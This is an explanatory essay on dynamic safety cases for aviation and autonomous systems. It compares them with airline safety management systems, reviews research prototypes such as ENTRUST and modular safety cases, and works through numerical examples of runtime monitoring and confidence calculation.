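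The reply is weaker when only people's knowledge has changed, not the world. NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020) reports Denney's view that a safety case should be an active document, which a team updates as it better understands the hazards and its protections against them. Suppose no new flying school had opened and traffic in the valley had always reached five aircraft an hour in summer. The original argument would then have been wrong about summer flights from the day it was approved, and a careful reviewer would have asked for a summer survey. The traditional view is correct here, but the example also supports monitoring, which would have caught the mistake that approval missed.

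Critics can still reasonably worry that a company will use monitoring to excuse weak evidence. One test is how much harm could happen before the monitor raises the alarm and someone responds. With five aircraft an hour, the 20-hour count takes about three and a half hours to pass its threshold, and the chance of a late sighting in that time is about 3%. With the 200-hour count, the chance is about 28%. A regulator might accept a short survey backed by the first monitor but refuse one backed by the second. If a single breach could be catastrophic, no monitor would be fast enough, and the evidence would have to be good before the first flight.

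### Hazards that nobody listed

A more serious objection is that monitors miss hazards that nobody foresaw. The first step maps known deficits to variables, so an unforeseen hazard has no variable, monitor or rule.

Suppose that a gliding club opens near the valley instead of a flying school. Glass-fibre gliders reflect radar weakly, so the company's radar often fails to detect them and the traffic count stays near 40. The crew's record also looks unchanged, because engineers calculate it from the radar recordings, which can't show that the crew missed an aircraft the radar never detected. Every box in the argument stays green while the risk of a collision rises. The monitors might even make matters worse if the managers take months of good readings as proof that the valley is quiet.

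Researchers have suggested several partial remedies. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) separates monitors for broken assumptions from confidence monitors, which keep a numerical score for each goal and are meant to help with risks discovered only during operation. The score can respond to an unexpected problem without a rule written for it, but only if the problem affects some of the data used to calculate it, and the gliders affect none of that data.

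Monitors can also look for anything unfamiliar, as Rushby had suggested for software. A camera system trained in clear weather could flag its first snowstorm even if none of its designers had thought of snow. Herd and Heinemann mention a framework by Schleiss and colleagues with a separate category of monitors for unknown unknowns, dangers that people don't know they are missing. Such monitors are useful only when a sensor can detect the unfamiliar thing.

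A different approach is to test the monitors. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) adds a second layer of monitors that can give reason to doubt the first. In the valley, the company could occasionally station an observer with binoculars on a hill and compare the observer's count with the radar's. The observer would soon see gliders that the radar had missed. The company would not need to have thought of gliders in advance, only to have suspected that the radar might miss something.

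Outcomes provide a further check. In their 2023 slides, Denney and colleagues conclude that a design is incomplete if harmful events become more frequent while all their known causes, and all the protections against them, behave as expected. If the risk is also above the agreed target, the design is unsafe and operation should stop. This check works for unforeseen hazards because nobody has to know the cause, but something has to go wrong first. Near misses are therefore a better signal than collisions, and a glider pilot who has to swerve will probably complain. The company could have a rule that makes every such complaint an urgent task, whatever its subject.

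None of this removes the objection. A dynamic safety case can reliably monitor the doubts that engineers have written down, and can catch some others if they show up in data that someone is collecting. But an ordinary safety case has the same blind spots and gives engineers fewer chances to discover them. The dynamic version is better as long as people don't treat a lack of alerts as evidence that the list of hazards is complete.

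### What the paper left unbuilt

The 2015 proposal is best read as an outline, since the paper's abstract offers only "the key elements required to move towards a formalization". Ratiu and colleagues point out that the founding research doesn't explain how to define the monitors, collect the data, link violations to the safety case or respond to them. Those tasks make up most of the practical work in all four steps.

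Two of the original authors were still working on some of this eight years later. In their 2023 slides, they wrote that engineers need to define what to update, when and how often. They distinguished updates during a mission from updates between missions, which have very different requirements. During a flight, software may have to act within seconds and without an engineer's help, while between flights a team can rerun its tests and ask for a review. Their next steps still included the process for changing the system, the monitors and the safety case in response to observations.

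The confidence structure was also a large gap. The 2015 paper makes confidence a basis for decisions, but *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024), an overview of safety assurance for systems that combine software and machinery, notes that most methods for assessing confidence do so at design time. A method that takes a panel of experts several weeks is of little use for a monitor that reports every hour. *CUBICS* finds that monitoring approaches also usually lack a way to pass their evidence up through a modular argument. The operating conditions may be uncertain too. If a claim holds only in dry weather, for example, the monitor needs a rule for whether drizzle counts as dry.

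Under the second rule, an engineer receives an urgent task when confidence falls below a threshold, and Diemert asks how anyone should choose that threshold. In the valley, the traffic limit of 2.5 aircraft an hour follows from the argument by simple division, but no similar calculation shows when confidence in the crew is too low. If the company sets the threshold at 0.9, engineers may spend too much time investigating noise, and if it chooses 0.5, the task may arrive after an accident. Herd and Heinemann's 2026 method also depends on well-chosen thresholds, and they expect that finding them in real applications may take extensive tuning and validation.

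## Safety case or safety management system, 2015 to 2023

The dynamic safety case proposed in 2015 needed people to collect data, interpret it and act on it, but the proposal did not specify who would do this. Airlines already employed such people. In January 2015, the FAA issued *Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders*, a rule requiring every airline operating under its main airline regulations to run a safety management system (SMS). An SMS and a dynamic safety case are both meant to keep an operation safe after approval, so a company might reasonably ask why it should pay for both.

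### How an airline's SMS works

In the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety Management Systems* (2015), the FAA defines a safety management system (SMS) as a "formal, top-down, organization-wide approach to managing safety risk" and to making sure that risk controls work. An SMS has four parts. Safety policy sets objectives and responsibilities. Safety risk management finds hazards and designs controls for them, and safety assurance checks whether the controls work in practice. Safety promotion covers training and communication.

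In an SMS, "assurance" is a set of processes for monitoring and correcting the operation. This is narrower than its meaning in a safety case, where it is the confidence justified by an argument and its evidence.

Each company must name an accountable executive, who controls the money and staff for the operation and keeps ultimate responsibility for its safety. The executive must review safety performance regularly and order action when it is poor. Few safety cases have an owner with that much control over the budget.

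To collect these data, the company must monitor its operations and surroundings, carry out audits, investigate incidents and look into hazards that other organisations report to it. It must also let employees report problems confidentially and without fear of reprisal. According to the FAA's *Safety Management Systems for Aviation Service Providers* (2024), confidential reports are more useful than anonymous ones because a trusted person can go back to the employee with questions while keeping the employee's name from the managers concerned.

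Managers then compare performance with the company's objectives. If performance is poor, they need to know whether people are using the controls as intended. If people aren't, perhaps because they lack training or tools, the company takes corrective action. If they are, the controls are inadequate and the company has to return to risk management, as it does when it discovers a new hazard.

The FAA illustrates this with a fictional company, Flyslow Aviation. An employee reports that the tool room has issued an uncalibrated tool to a technician. Investigators learn that the tool room has switched from manual to computerised tracking since its last audit. The manager in charge rates the risk as moderate, and a group of managers and employees agrees on new controls, including a check of expiry dates at the start of each shift. Flyslow then monitors the tool room for a set period, finds no further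 cases and closes the matter.

This is close to the cycle of identifying, monitoring, analysing and responding that Denney, Pai and Habli proposed for safety cases. It even detects a change that nobody had recognised as a hazard. But nobody at Flyslow ever has to ask which safety claims depended on calibrated tools.

### What each one lacks

An SMS must include a written safety policy and a description of its processes. The company also keeps records of its risk decisions for as long as the controls matter, and of its monitoring for at least five years. With good records, an engineer can trace a finding to a hazard and its controls. However, the regulations don't require an argument that all the controls together make the operation acceptably safe, so there may be nothing to show how far the damage from one failed control spreads. The FAA warns that organisations commonly treat each report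 or audit finding in isolation, so they can miss problems in the wider system.

A safety case has the opposite weakness. It sets out the reasoning but depends on other people to supply the data and do the work. Denney told NASA in 2020 that people had unfairly criticised safety cases because of a perception that "you get it approved and then forget about it". The Nimrod's neglected safety case had shown that this perception had some basis. British military rules are now meant to prevent such neglect. For example, under *RA1205 Issue 8*, periodic reviews of an aircraft's safety case should consider new safety technology from across the aviation industry.

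Some people want the safety case to take over from the safety management system. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, argues that larger airlines should write one for their whole operation and can afford the specialist staff, because the cost is trivial compared with an accident's. Most earlier safety cases in civil aviation were narrower in scope. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, wrote one in 2001 for flying aircraft closer together vertically, and the UK regulator requires one when an airline plans a radical change.

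On Britain's main-line railways, by contrast, the government replaced the safety case regime in 2006 with a requirement to maintain an SMS and hold a certificate showing that the regulator had accepted it. According to the Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations* (2006), the change implemented a European directive meant to harmonise regulation and open up international rail services. Network Rail, which manages the track, was concerned that train operators would no longer have to comply with its safety case. The government replied that the directive treated all the companies as equal partners who had to cooperate.

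Ten years later, the Department for Transport's *Post Implementation Review of the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety)* concluded that the new rules were working well, and 71% of 56 survey respondents agreed. The survey is weak evidence that railways can do without safety cases, because it collected opinions about the regulations and did not compare accident risk under the two regimes. The change was also smaller than it sounds, since the review calls the two requirements "similar" and main-line companies still needed the regulator's acceptance before they could operate.

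### A rise in unstable landings

An approach is unstable if the aircraft is, for example, too fast or too high when it should have settled on its path to the runway. The crew should then abandon the landing and try again, but crews sometimes land anyway. In *Unstable*, Werfelman (2019) reported that US accident investigators had repeated their warnings about unstable approaches and urged pilots to follow the procedures.

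Suppose an airline flies regularly to an airport with a short runway. The figures here are invented. In a normal period, 100 of every 10,000 approaches are unstable. Crews abandon 70 of these and land from the other 30. Then flight data show that landings from unstable approaches have doubled to 60.

The airline's SMS staff first check whether crews are following the procedure. If 100 approaches are still unstable but crews now abandon only 40 of them, the crews probably need retraining. If 200 are unstable and crews still abandon 70% of them, the crews are behaving as before and something else has changed.

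Confidential reports from pilots explain the second pattern in the data. To reduce noise, air traffic controllers have started keeping arriving aircraft high for longer, which leaves crews with a steep descent. The airline has to notify the controllers because they can reduce the hazard. It also designs a new control, such as slowing down earlier, and must judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable before using it. A manager is responsible for each step, and the accountable executive sees the results.

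Now suppose that the airline also has a safety case for using the short runway. The argument allows four overruns in 10 million landings, counting only those that follow an unstable landing, and estimates that one unstable landing in 10,000 ends in an overrun. The old rate of overruns was

30/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 3 in 10 million.

The claim holds only up to 40 unstable landings. With 60, the figure is 6 in 10 million, so the claim has failed. An engineer can follow the links and see that the approval to use this runway is in doubt, while the claims about engine failure and cabin fires are unaffected. The airline might then stop using the runway in wet weather until the number of unstable landings falls.

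Without the safety case, the SMS staff could easily stop too early. If the new control reduces unstable landings from 60 to 45, they may record a 25% improvement and close the matter, although the number is still above 40. The safety case also depends on the SMS, because otherwise no one would have the job of counting unstable landings and comparing the total with 40, and even someone who noticed an increase would lack the pilots' reports that explain it.

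### The 2018 plan for in-time safety management

An airline that reviews its data every quarter may find the increase months after it began. To shorten this delay, NASA planned a "real-time system-wide safety assurance" system for all US airspace, to be introduced in stages between 2015 and 2045. It would combine data from aircraft and air traffic control to detect and predict threats.

In the National Academies' *In-Time Aviation Safety Management* (2018), an expert committee supported the aim but found the term "real time" confusing, because some risks appear only as trends over days or longer. It recommended an in-time aviation safety management system, where "in time" means early enough to prevent harm. The system would monitor the airspace, assess the data, and then recommend or take action.

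The time spans below come from the National Academies' plan, partly through NASA's summary of it in a 2020 briefing. The committee mentions the collision warning, and the other examples are illustrations.

| Time span | What the system looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Immediate danger | A device warns pilots that another aircraft is too close. |
| Minutes to hours | Rapid changes that increase risk | A storm is approaching an airport where a landing aid has just failed. |
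| Days | Longer-term trends | Unstable approaches to one runway have become more common. |
| Long periods | New kinds of risk to add to the list | Old data reveal that a certain mix of traffic often comes before near misses. |

The system would focus on risks that call for action before or during a flight. Werfelman (2018) explains in *Managing the Evolution of Safety* that it would not try to predict catastrophic equipment failures. It would look especially for combinations of factors that seem unimportant individually. For instance, a tired crew, a wet runway and a late change of route might each be acceptable alone but together could justify a delay.

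The committee identified ten research projects, all difficult and urgent. Technical obstacles included combining data in different formats. Data on how pilots and controllers perform was also hard to collect, partly because of privacy, and operators would ignore a system they didn't trust. Cost might be the greatest barrier to adoption, because airlines were already extremely safe and might see little reason to buy expensive new equipment unless regulators required it.

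The plan would make the SMS faster and create a new need for an explicit safety argument, but would not supply one. The committee noted that there was no accepted way to certify such a system, which would have to change quickly and still be safe. A system that can act by itself can act wrongly, as the display computers on American Airlines Flight 903 did, so somebody would have to argue that its interventions would prevent more harm than they caused.

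### An SMS made of indicators

In 2023 Denney and colleagues at NASA Ames proposed a direct link between the safety case and the safety management system (SMS). Their slides quote the FAA's definition of an SMS and describe an "operational SMS" as a collection of indicators. Each indicator belongs to an element of the assurance case, which may be a claim, an assumption, a requirement or an item of evidence, and sets a threshold for a metric over a stated amount of operation.

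The slides apply this to an aircraft that lands with the help of cameras. One metric is the number of short landings in every 10,000. Others can give earlier warning, such as how often an aircraft descends below its required height on the final approach, or how often the navigation software fails to estimate its position reliably. The slides also include metrics for how accurately the cameras locate the runway in test data, simulations and flight tests, so engineers can compare the original evidence with experience in service.

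For the airline with the short runway, the indicator would be "no more than 40 unstable landings in 10,000", attached to the claim about overruns. If the count were 60, the SMS staff would receive it along with the claim it affected. A fall to 45 would still count as a failure because it is above the limit of 40.

The slides also cover cases where a cause of harm becomes more common but the protections against it work as well as before. If the overall risk is still below the agreed target, they suggest that the company either strengthen the protections or accept the extra risk. If the risk is above the target, the design is probably unsafe and needs new protections. The airline is above its target because unstable approaches have doubled while crews still abandon the same share of them. If the number of unstable approaches stayed the same, crews would have to abandon 80% of them instead of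 70% to get back to 40 unstable landings.

Linking indicators to safety claims is most useful when nothing has gone visibly wrong. Denney and Pai describe "practical drift", in which people gradually relax safety measures to improve performance and take the lack of accidents as a sign that this is safe. They compare it to keeping up with traffic when everyone is speeding. A safety management system that mainly tracks accidents may miss this drift, while an indicator attached to the original claim can show that the safety margin has gone.

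But a collection of indicators is much less than what the FAA means by an SMS. It has no accountable executive, training or confidential reports. Flyslow learned about its uncalibrated tool from one employee, and nobody would probably have created an indicator for it in advance. The airline's indicator would have shown the increase in unstable landings but not the controllers' new noise policy. "Operational SMS" is therefore a misleading name for a connection between an SMS and a safety case. Denney and Pai acknowledged in 2024 that using their framework in practice would require fitting it into existing SMSs and considering who is responsible for what.

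### Dividing the work

The safety case and the safety management system (SMS) are better understood as parts of one arrangement than as rivals. Lord Cullen had already combined them after Piper Alpha by making safety management a required part of an operator's safety case. The SMS provides the people, the data and the authority to act, and the safety case records what must remain true for the operation to be acceptably safe. SMS staff use the safety case to identify what they need to measure, and their findings can lead to changes in its argument.

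Safety cases and safety management systems do compete for money and for regulators' attention, as the British railways show. A full safety case for a whole operation would also be excessive for many small companies. The FAA exempts operators from some of its SMS rules, including the one on confidential reporting, if a single pilot does all the work. Such a pilot would gain little from maintaining a large formal argument. The argument for having both is strongest where a system is new or its safety margin is thin, as on the short runway.

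The problem is harder when one company has the data and another has the safety argument. In another of the FAA's examples, a Flyslow pilot reports that the flight management system, which guides the aircraft along its route, made a wrong turn near high ground. The crew corrected it in clear daylight, but at night the same error could cause a crash. Flyslow notifies the aircraft's manufacturer, which notifies the supplier of the navigation database. The notices include the type of equipment, the place and the wrong turn, but companies may leave out confidential details such as how they found the hazard.

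Flyslow has probably never seen the manufacturer's safety argument, so it can't tell which claim the wrong turn undermines. The manufacturer's engineers have to work this out from a single event, without knowing how many flights passed the same point safely. An indicator shared between the companies could provide that number, but they would first have to agree on what to count and who may see the data. Since 2024 the FAA's rules on safety management systems (SMS) have covered aircraft manufacturers as well as airlines, and existing manufacturers have until May 2027 to put an SMS into operation. Both companies will then have the staff and procedures to exchange such findings, although neither has to link them to a safety claim.

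## Prototypes and case studies, 2017 to 2026

Denney, Pai and Habli outlined the dynamic safety case in 2015 but did not build one. Over the next decade, several research groups built parts of one, mostly for robots and for software that changes its own configuration. Nearly all of these groups used simulations or worked examples.

The most complete prototype is ENTRUST, a method for developing self-adaptive software together with its assurance case. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) describes the method and reports tests on two systems. Habli and Kelly were on the team, so ENTRUST draws on both the 2015 proposal and the earlier York work on safety arguments.

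### An argument with gaps for run time

Self-adaptive software usually runs a loop in which it monitors the system, analyses whether the system still meets its requirements, plans a new configuration if necessary, and carries out the plan. The analysis needs facts that nobody has before deployment, such as how fast a sensor is currently working.

ENTRUST therefore splits the work on the assurance case between engineers and software. Before deployment, engineers prove what they can about the loop, for example that it never gets stuck, and then write an argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) with placeholders for the evidence they can't yet obtain. During operation, software fills in the placeholders each time the system changes its configuration.

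Both stages use model checking, in which a program examines every state that a mathematical model of the system can reach. The tool UPPAAL checks the loop before deployment, and PRISM, which handles probabilistic models, checks the possible configurations while the system runs.

The main case study is an unmanned underwater vehicle that takes ocean measurements with three sensors and can't contact its operators during a mission. It has four requirements:

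1. Take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements in every 10 metres.
2. Use no more than 120 joules on the sensors over that distance.
3. If several configurations meet both limits, choose the one with the lowest cost. In the example, the cost is E + 200/s, where E is the sensors' energy use in joules and s is the speed in metres per second.
4. Stop if the software can't find a suitable configuration within two seconds of a change in a sensor.

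Engineers can prove the fourth requirement in advance because it must hold whatever the sensors do. The first three depend on the state of the sensors, so engineers can't gather evidence for them until they know that state.

### One slow sensor

At first the vehicle travels at 2.8 metres per second with sensors 2 and 3 switched on, each taking four measurements a second. It covers 10 metres in about 3.6 seconds, so the two sensors take about 29 measurements over that distance, though some are not accurate enough to count.

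Sensor 3 then slows to one measurement a second. The pair can now take only about 18 measurements in 10 metres, so the vehicle can't reach 20 even if all of them are accurate. Calinescu and colleagues calculate that 13 of them would be accurate.

PRISM evaluates 147 alternatives: seven combinations of sensors at 21 speeds each. The software discards those that break either limit and chooses the best of the rest, sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 metres per second. Sensor 1 measures faster than sensor 3 did at its best, but it uses 3 joules per measurement instead of 2.1. The new pair takes about 28 measurements over 10 metres, using about 77 joules. The vehicle switches sensor 1 on, switches sensor 3 off and then speeds up.

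The software then completes the assurance case by recording the new configuration and attaching PRISM's results as evidence for the first three requirements. The proof about stopping does not change. The software also keeps the earlier versions, so an investigator could later find out why the vehicle was using a particular configuration.

On a laptop, verifying each general property of the loop before deployment took less than 12 minutes. The checks during operation took less than 1.5 seconds for the underwater vehicle and less than 2 seconds for the second case study, a currency-trading system with 64 configurations, given two possible providers for each of six services. But the time grows exponentially with the size of the system. A vehicle with six sensors would have 1,323 configurations at the same 21 speeds, and Calinescu and colleagues consider the current version suitable only for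 systems with up to hundreds of configurations.

In a 2,100-second simulation, the vehicle adapted to a series of sensor failures and recoveries. If it had kept its original configuration, it would have taken only 7 to 15 accurate measurements per 10 metres during the failures.

The researchers themselves judged both the decisions and the assurance cases, and all the failures were simulated. They also assumed that the requirements were correct and that the vehicle would carry out its instructions, leaving both points to a conventional assurance case. ENTRUST replaces only the evidence and keeps the claims and the structure of the argument fixed, whereas the 2015 proposal also included rules that could remove part of an argument.

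The run-time proof is also reliable only if the model behind it is accurate. The underwater vehicle monitors how often each sensor takes a measurement, but not how accurate the measurements are. If algae grew over sensor 1, the sensor might still take five measurements a second but get most of them wrong. PRISM would keep using the old accuracy figure, and the assurance case would still show that the vehicle met its first requirement.

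### Trading certainty for speed

Two members of the ENTRUST team, Weyns and Calinescu, also helped to write *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues, 2019), which sets out a broader goal. "Perpetual assurances" are a process in which people and the system itself keep producing evidence that the system meets its requirements, from the first design to the end of its life. The paper lists 15 sources of uncertainty that make this necessary. Some are technical, such as noisy sensors, and others come from people and organisations. For instance, the owner of an outside service may change it without telling the companies that rely on it.

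They also set ten requirements for any solution. One is that the software must finish updating the argument before the system does anything the old argument doesn't cover. Another is that the tools and people producing the evidence need evidence of their own. A model checker that runs during operation, for example, would need certification for that use. Auditors must also be able to read the results.

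The deadline is hard to meet if the checks are slow. Weyns and colleagues use a simulated health service to compare two ways of checking. The service analyses vital signs from a device the patient wears, and can change the patient's medication or call an ambulance. Each of its three main functions has five possible providers, with different prices and failure rates. The software has to choose a combination that fails less than 2% of the time and costs less than 8 cents per use on average.

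The first method uses PRISM to calculate the model's exact failure rate. The second estimates the rate from a sample of simulations. Sampling was faster, and its advantage grew as the researchers added providers. At its strictest setting, sampling kept the service within the failure limit with 95% confidence. Looser settings saved more time but gave less accurate results.

By a rough calculation, estimating a 2% failure rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 750 simulations, and estimating it to within half a point takes about 3,000. If the software has to use a smaller sample to meet its deadline, the assurance case should record this, because the evidence for the claim is weaker.

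Both methods adjust numbers in a model that people have already written. Weyns and colleagues report a growing understanding of how to handle uncertain values, but they consider dealing with new goals or unanticipated parts of the system largely an open problem.

### Assumed and observed failure rates

A simpler use of operational data is to check the numbers in an existing safety case. Engineers often take component failure rates from handbooks or vendors, and these rates may be wrong for a particular factory. In *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, Jaradat and Punnekkat calculate how far each rate could rise before the safety claim fails, and propose comparing this maximum with the rate observed in service.

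The example is a driverless vehicle that carries materials around a factory where people also work. Two laser sensors detect obstacles up to 30 metres away. The hazard is that the vehicle stops detecting obstacles while moving. A fault tree combines the components' failure rates into a predicted figure for this hazard of 7.36 × 10⁻⁸, against a limit of 10⁻⁷. The gap determines how much worse any one component could be without exceeding the limit, if the others perform as assumed.

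| Failure | Assumed rate per hour | Maximum rate per hour | Maximum ÷ assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring between the battery and the control system | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 8.02 × 10⁻¹² | 1.6 |
| Vehicle stays connected to a dead battery | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 6.02 × 10⁻¹² | 2 |
| Control system | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 3.41 × 10⁻¹² | 8.5 |
| One laser sensor | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.63 × 10⁻⁶ | About 8,000 |

The system could tolerate one laser sensor being thousands of times less reliable than assumed, because the other would still detect obstacles. The control system has no backup, so its margin is much smaller. Jaradat and Punnekkat write each maximum failure rate into a "safety contract", which is linked to the fault tree and to the part of the GSN argument that relies on the rate. If the observed rate reaches this maximum, which comes from the safety argument, software marks the contract as broken, and an engineer can follow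 the links to the claims in doubt.

However, the example seems to mix up its units. The predicted 7.36 × 10⁻⁸ is the chance of a failure in a year of 8,760 hours, but the limit of 10⁻⁷ applies to each hour. This makes the maximum rates far too strict and almost impossible to monitor. At its maximum rate in the table, the control system would fail about once in 290 billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles running day and night would need more than 33,000 years to accumulate that many hours. Any failure would break the contract, and decades without one would do little to confirm the assumed rate.

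If engineers applied the limit per hour, the control system's maximum failure rate would be close to 10⁻⁷ per hour. At that rate, the same fleet would average one failure in a little over a year, so monitoring could reveal an unreliable control system within a few years. Jaradat and Punnekkat attach the contracts to the argument, but their example ends before monitoring begins and they report no observed failure rates.

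### Arguments assembled from modules

A group of robots can change which sensors it uses, as well as its settings. If one robot's distance sensor breaks, the robot might use measurements from another robot nearby. The old safety argument would then refer to a sensor that is no longer in use.

In *Design-time Specification of Dynamic Modular Safety Cases*, Mirzaei, Cârlan and colleagues (2022) propose building the safety argument from modules that match the system's services. Their example is a factory robot that maps obstacles. The mapping service combines a distance sensor, software that detects obstacles and software that draws the map. Before deployment, engineers write a complete argument, with evidence, for each part. The argument for the mapping service refers to these three arguments and contains a formula for combining the parts' failure rates.

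Suppose the three parts fail 1, 2 and 3 times per million hours, and the limit for the mapping service is 8. The total is 6, so the claim holds. Now the distance sensor breaks, and the only replacement is a sensor on a second robot that fails 4 times per million hours. The software would replace the first sensor's module with the second's, get a total of 9 and reject the configuration. (These figures are invented.)

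The check is similar to matching guarantees with demands in a ConSert, but here the software also assembles a new argument for people to read. Mirzaei and colleagues consider ENTRUST too slow for such systems because it verifies every requirement again after each change. Reusing finished modules should be faster. They describe how the run-time check would work but do not report how long it takes, and they leave the formal rules for checking module compatibility to later work. They built an extension to FASTEN, an engineering tool, that lets engineers write the modules and link them to the services.

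Mirzaei and colleagues justify automation by the number of possible configurations. They count 20 in their example, which is the number of ways to choose three of six services, but most of those choices leave out something the robot needs, such as a distance sensor. If each robot offers one service of each kind, only eight combinations contain all three kinds, and engineers could easily write eight arguments by hand. Automation is easier to justify for real systems, which, as the paper points out, can have thousands of configurations.

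The method also assumes that the argument for a basic service still holds when another robot uses that service. This is doubtful for the borrowed sensor, because the second robot sees the factory from a different position and its measurements have to travel over a radio link. Unless an engineer has written a module about the link, the formula omits it and the total will be too low.

### Regenerating an argument after a new proof

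*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* automates the connection between a mathematical proof and the safety argument that relies on it. Its example is a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear storage facility and measures radiation. The robot slows if radiation reaches a warning level and halts at a critical level. A separate safety controller enforces these rules and ignores the operator's commands in both cases.

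Engineers keep a file of the properties they want to prove. When they save a change to it, a plugin reruns PRISM and generates a new GSN argument, with one claim for each property, the formula as context and PRISM's result as evidence. Nobody has to copy results by hand, which removes a common cause of mismatches between an argument and its evidence.

The plugin can't check whether a formula means what the engineers think it means. The researchers say one property guarantees that warning-level radiation always makes the robot enter its caution mode. But the formula requires only that, at some point, the robot is in caution mode while radiation is at the warning level. A robot that ignored the first warning and entered caution mode at the second would satisfy it. An automatically generated argument could therefore be up to date and still support the wrong claim.

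So far the researchers have built only the part that works before deployment. Engineers still add the links to run-time monitors by hand, and the researchers have left the monitors for future work.

Research on collaborative robots (cobots), which work close to people, is at a similarly early stage. In *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025) observe that practical applications of dynamic safety cases "remain scarce". They propose argument patterns and safety indicators based on existing standards for these robots. They also suggest adding a digital twin, a simulation of the real robot, to reduce uncertainty about the robot's safety during operation.

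### Do safety cases make systems safer?

None of these studies measures accidents or compares people's decisions with and without a dynamic safety case. ENTRUST comes closest, since its underwater vehicle performed much better than one with a fixed configuration. But that is evidence for adaptation rather than for the assurance case, because the software chose the new sensors before it completed the argument. The vehicle would have taken the same measurements without the argument.

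A test of the argument itself would have to involve people. Researchers could, for example, ask two groups of operators to approve or reject new configurations, some of them unsafe. One group would see the completed assurance case and the other only the sensor data. If the first group caught more unsafe configurations, that would be evidence that the argument helps.

The same gap exists for ordinary safety cases. Habli, who helped develop both the 2015 proposal and ENTRUST, concluded with Alexander and Hawkins in 2021 that the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is "weak". The main study of whether assurance cases work, by Rinehart and colleagues for NASA in 2017, relied on published literature and on interviews in which people described their own practice. Reports from large projects such as the Channel Tunnel are little more than detailed anecdotes. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins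 add that a case study used only to illustrate a method can explain it but has no external validity, so its results can't be assumed to hold elsewhere. Most of the prototypes above are case studies of this kind.

They also partly defend safety cases, arguing that weak evidence that safety cases work does not show they are useless, and that few other safety activities have been shown to work either. Some criticisms rest on false premises, such as that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. But they take other criticisms seriously, including the risk that people writing a safety case look only for evidence that their system is safe. They also accept that money spent on a safety case might do more good elsewhere, for instance in following detailed technical standards. They think researchers should ask whether safety cases work better than such alternatives, and in what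 circumstances.

Accident figures alone are unlikely to settle whether dynamic safety cases improve safety, because accidents are so rare. Suppose two equal fleets operate for several years, and the first, with ordinary safety cases, has ten accidents while the second, with dynamic ones, has five. If both fleets were equally safe, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in favour of the second fleet about 15% of the time.

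Habli, Alexander and Hawkins therefore want researchers to spell out how a safety case is supposed to prevent harm and then test the intermediate steps. They sketch a study of aircraft software that compares a GSN safety case, a detailed list of hazards, and the documents that DO-178C already requires. Researchers would first check whether engineers better understood how software failures contribute to hazards, then count safety events caused by software over five years of operation. The benefit may depend on the system. A clearer argument might add little for familiar wheel-braking software but prevent some failures in software that taxis an aircraft by itself.

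Such a study would be expensive and would need access to real projects. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins think that observing how engineers use safety cases at work is more practical. It could also show whether engineers come to understand their system through the manual work of writing a safety case, which researchers often treat as a weakness. This matters especially for dynamic safety cases. If engineers do learn this way, software that rewrites the argument after every sensor failure could keep the document accurate while the engineers responsible for the system understand it less.

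## Calculating what operational data does to the argument, 2020 to 2026

The prototypes react to clear events, such as a sensor slowing down, but operational data is often less clear. If a safeguard fails four times in ten uses when engineers expected two or three, somebody has to decide whether the safeguard has got worse, the original estimate was wrong or the result is just bad luck. Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai, two of the three engineers behind the 2015 proposal, have worked on the calculations for such decisions. They often take as their example an unmanned aircraft that uses a camera to steer itself along a runway.

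### An aircraft that taxis by camera

The aircraft carries a camera on its wing. A neural network estimates from each image how far the nose wheel is from the painted centreline and the angle between the aircraft's heading and the runway. An ordinary controller then uses these estimates to steer. The main danger is a lateral runway excursion, in which the aircraft rolls off the side of the runway.

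In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) calculate confidence while the aircraft is moving. Their statistical model uses the camera image, the network's estimates and the aircraft's recent positions to calculate a probability for each range of true positions. The "assurance measure" is the total probability that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the centreline. The model also forecasts about two seconds ahead, a period based on how long the aircraft would take to leave the runway after passing the 2-metre limit.

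If the model gives a probability of at least 30% that the aircraft is beyond the limit, the claim of safe taxiing no longer holds. Software turns the result into a command to continue, slow down or stop. The engineers chose 30% by judgement, because a lower figure would make the aircraft stop too often and a higher one might let it leave the runway.

They tested the model in a flight simulator. In one test, a network trained in clear weather had to work under an overcast sky. The network's own estimate showed only 1% of the cases in which the aircraft was more than 2 metres off the line, while the model detected 99%. The model also rejected 20% of acceptable positions, which could mean many unnecessary stops.

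### From the runway to the safety case

The assurance measure helps the aircraft during a single taxi operation. For the longer term, in 2024 Denney and Pai proposed a framework that uses results from many operations to recalculate the risk in the safety case. Their example is taxiing at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk, in poor visibility.

They draw the possible accident as a chain of events with barriers between them. A faulty controller or hidden runway markings can take the aircraft too far from the centreline, and from there it can leave the runway. One barrier, perception failover, disengages the neural network when the aircraft strays. Emergency braking is the last barrier before the aircraft leaves the runway. A barrier's integrity is the probability that it works when needed.

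| Term | Meaning | Taxiing example |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Something engineers can observe directly | Whether the network disengaged when it should have |
| Metric | A value calculated from measures | The number of failed disengagements |
| Indicator | A metric with a threshold over a stated amount of operation | No more than 2 failed disengagements in 10 taxi operations |
| Target | The highest acceptable probability of the accident | One excursion per million taxi operations |

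Engineers divide the target among the events and barriers so that each has its own limit. This step is easy to get wrong. Denney and Pai suppose that 10% of taxiing takes place in these wet, dark conditions, and allow one excursion in 100,000 such operations. But a million taxi operations include 100,000 of these, so this limit uses up the whole target and allows no excursions in the other 900,000.

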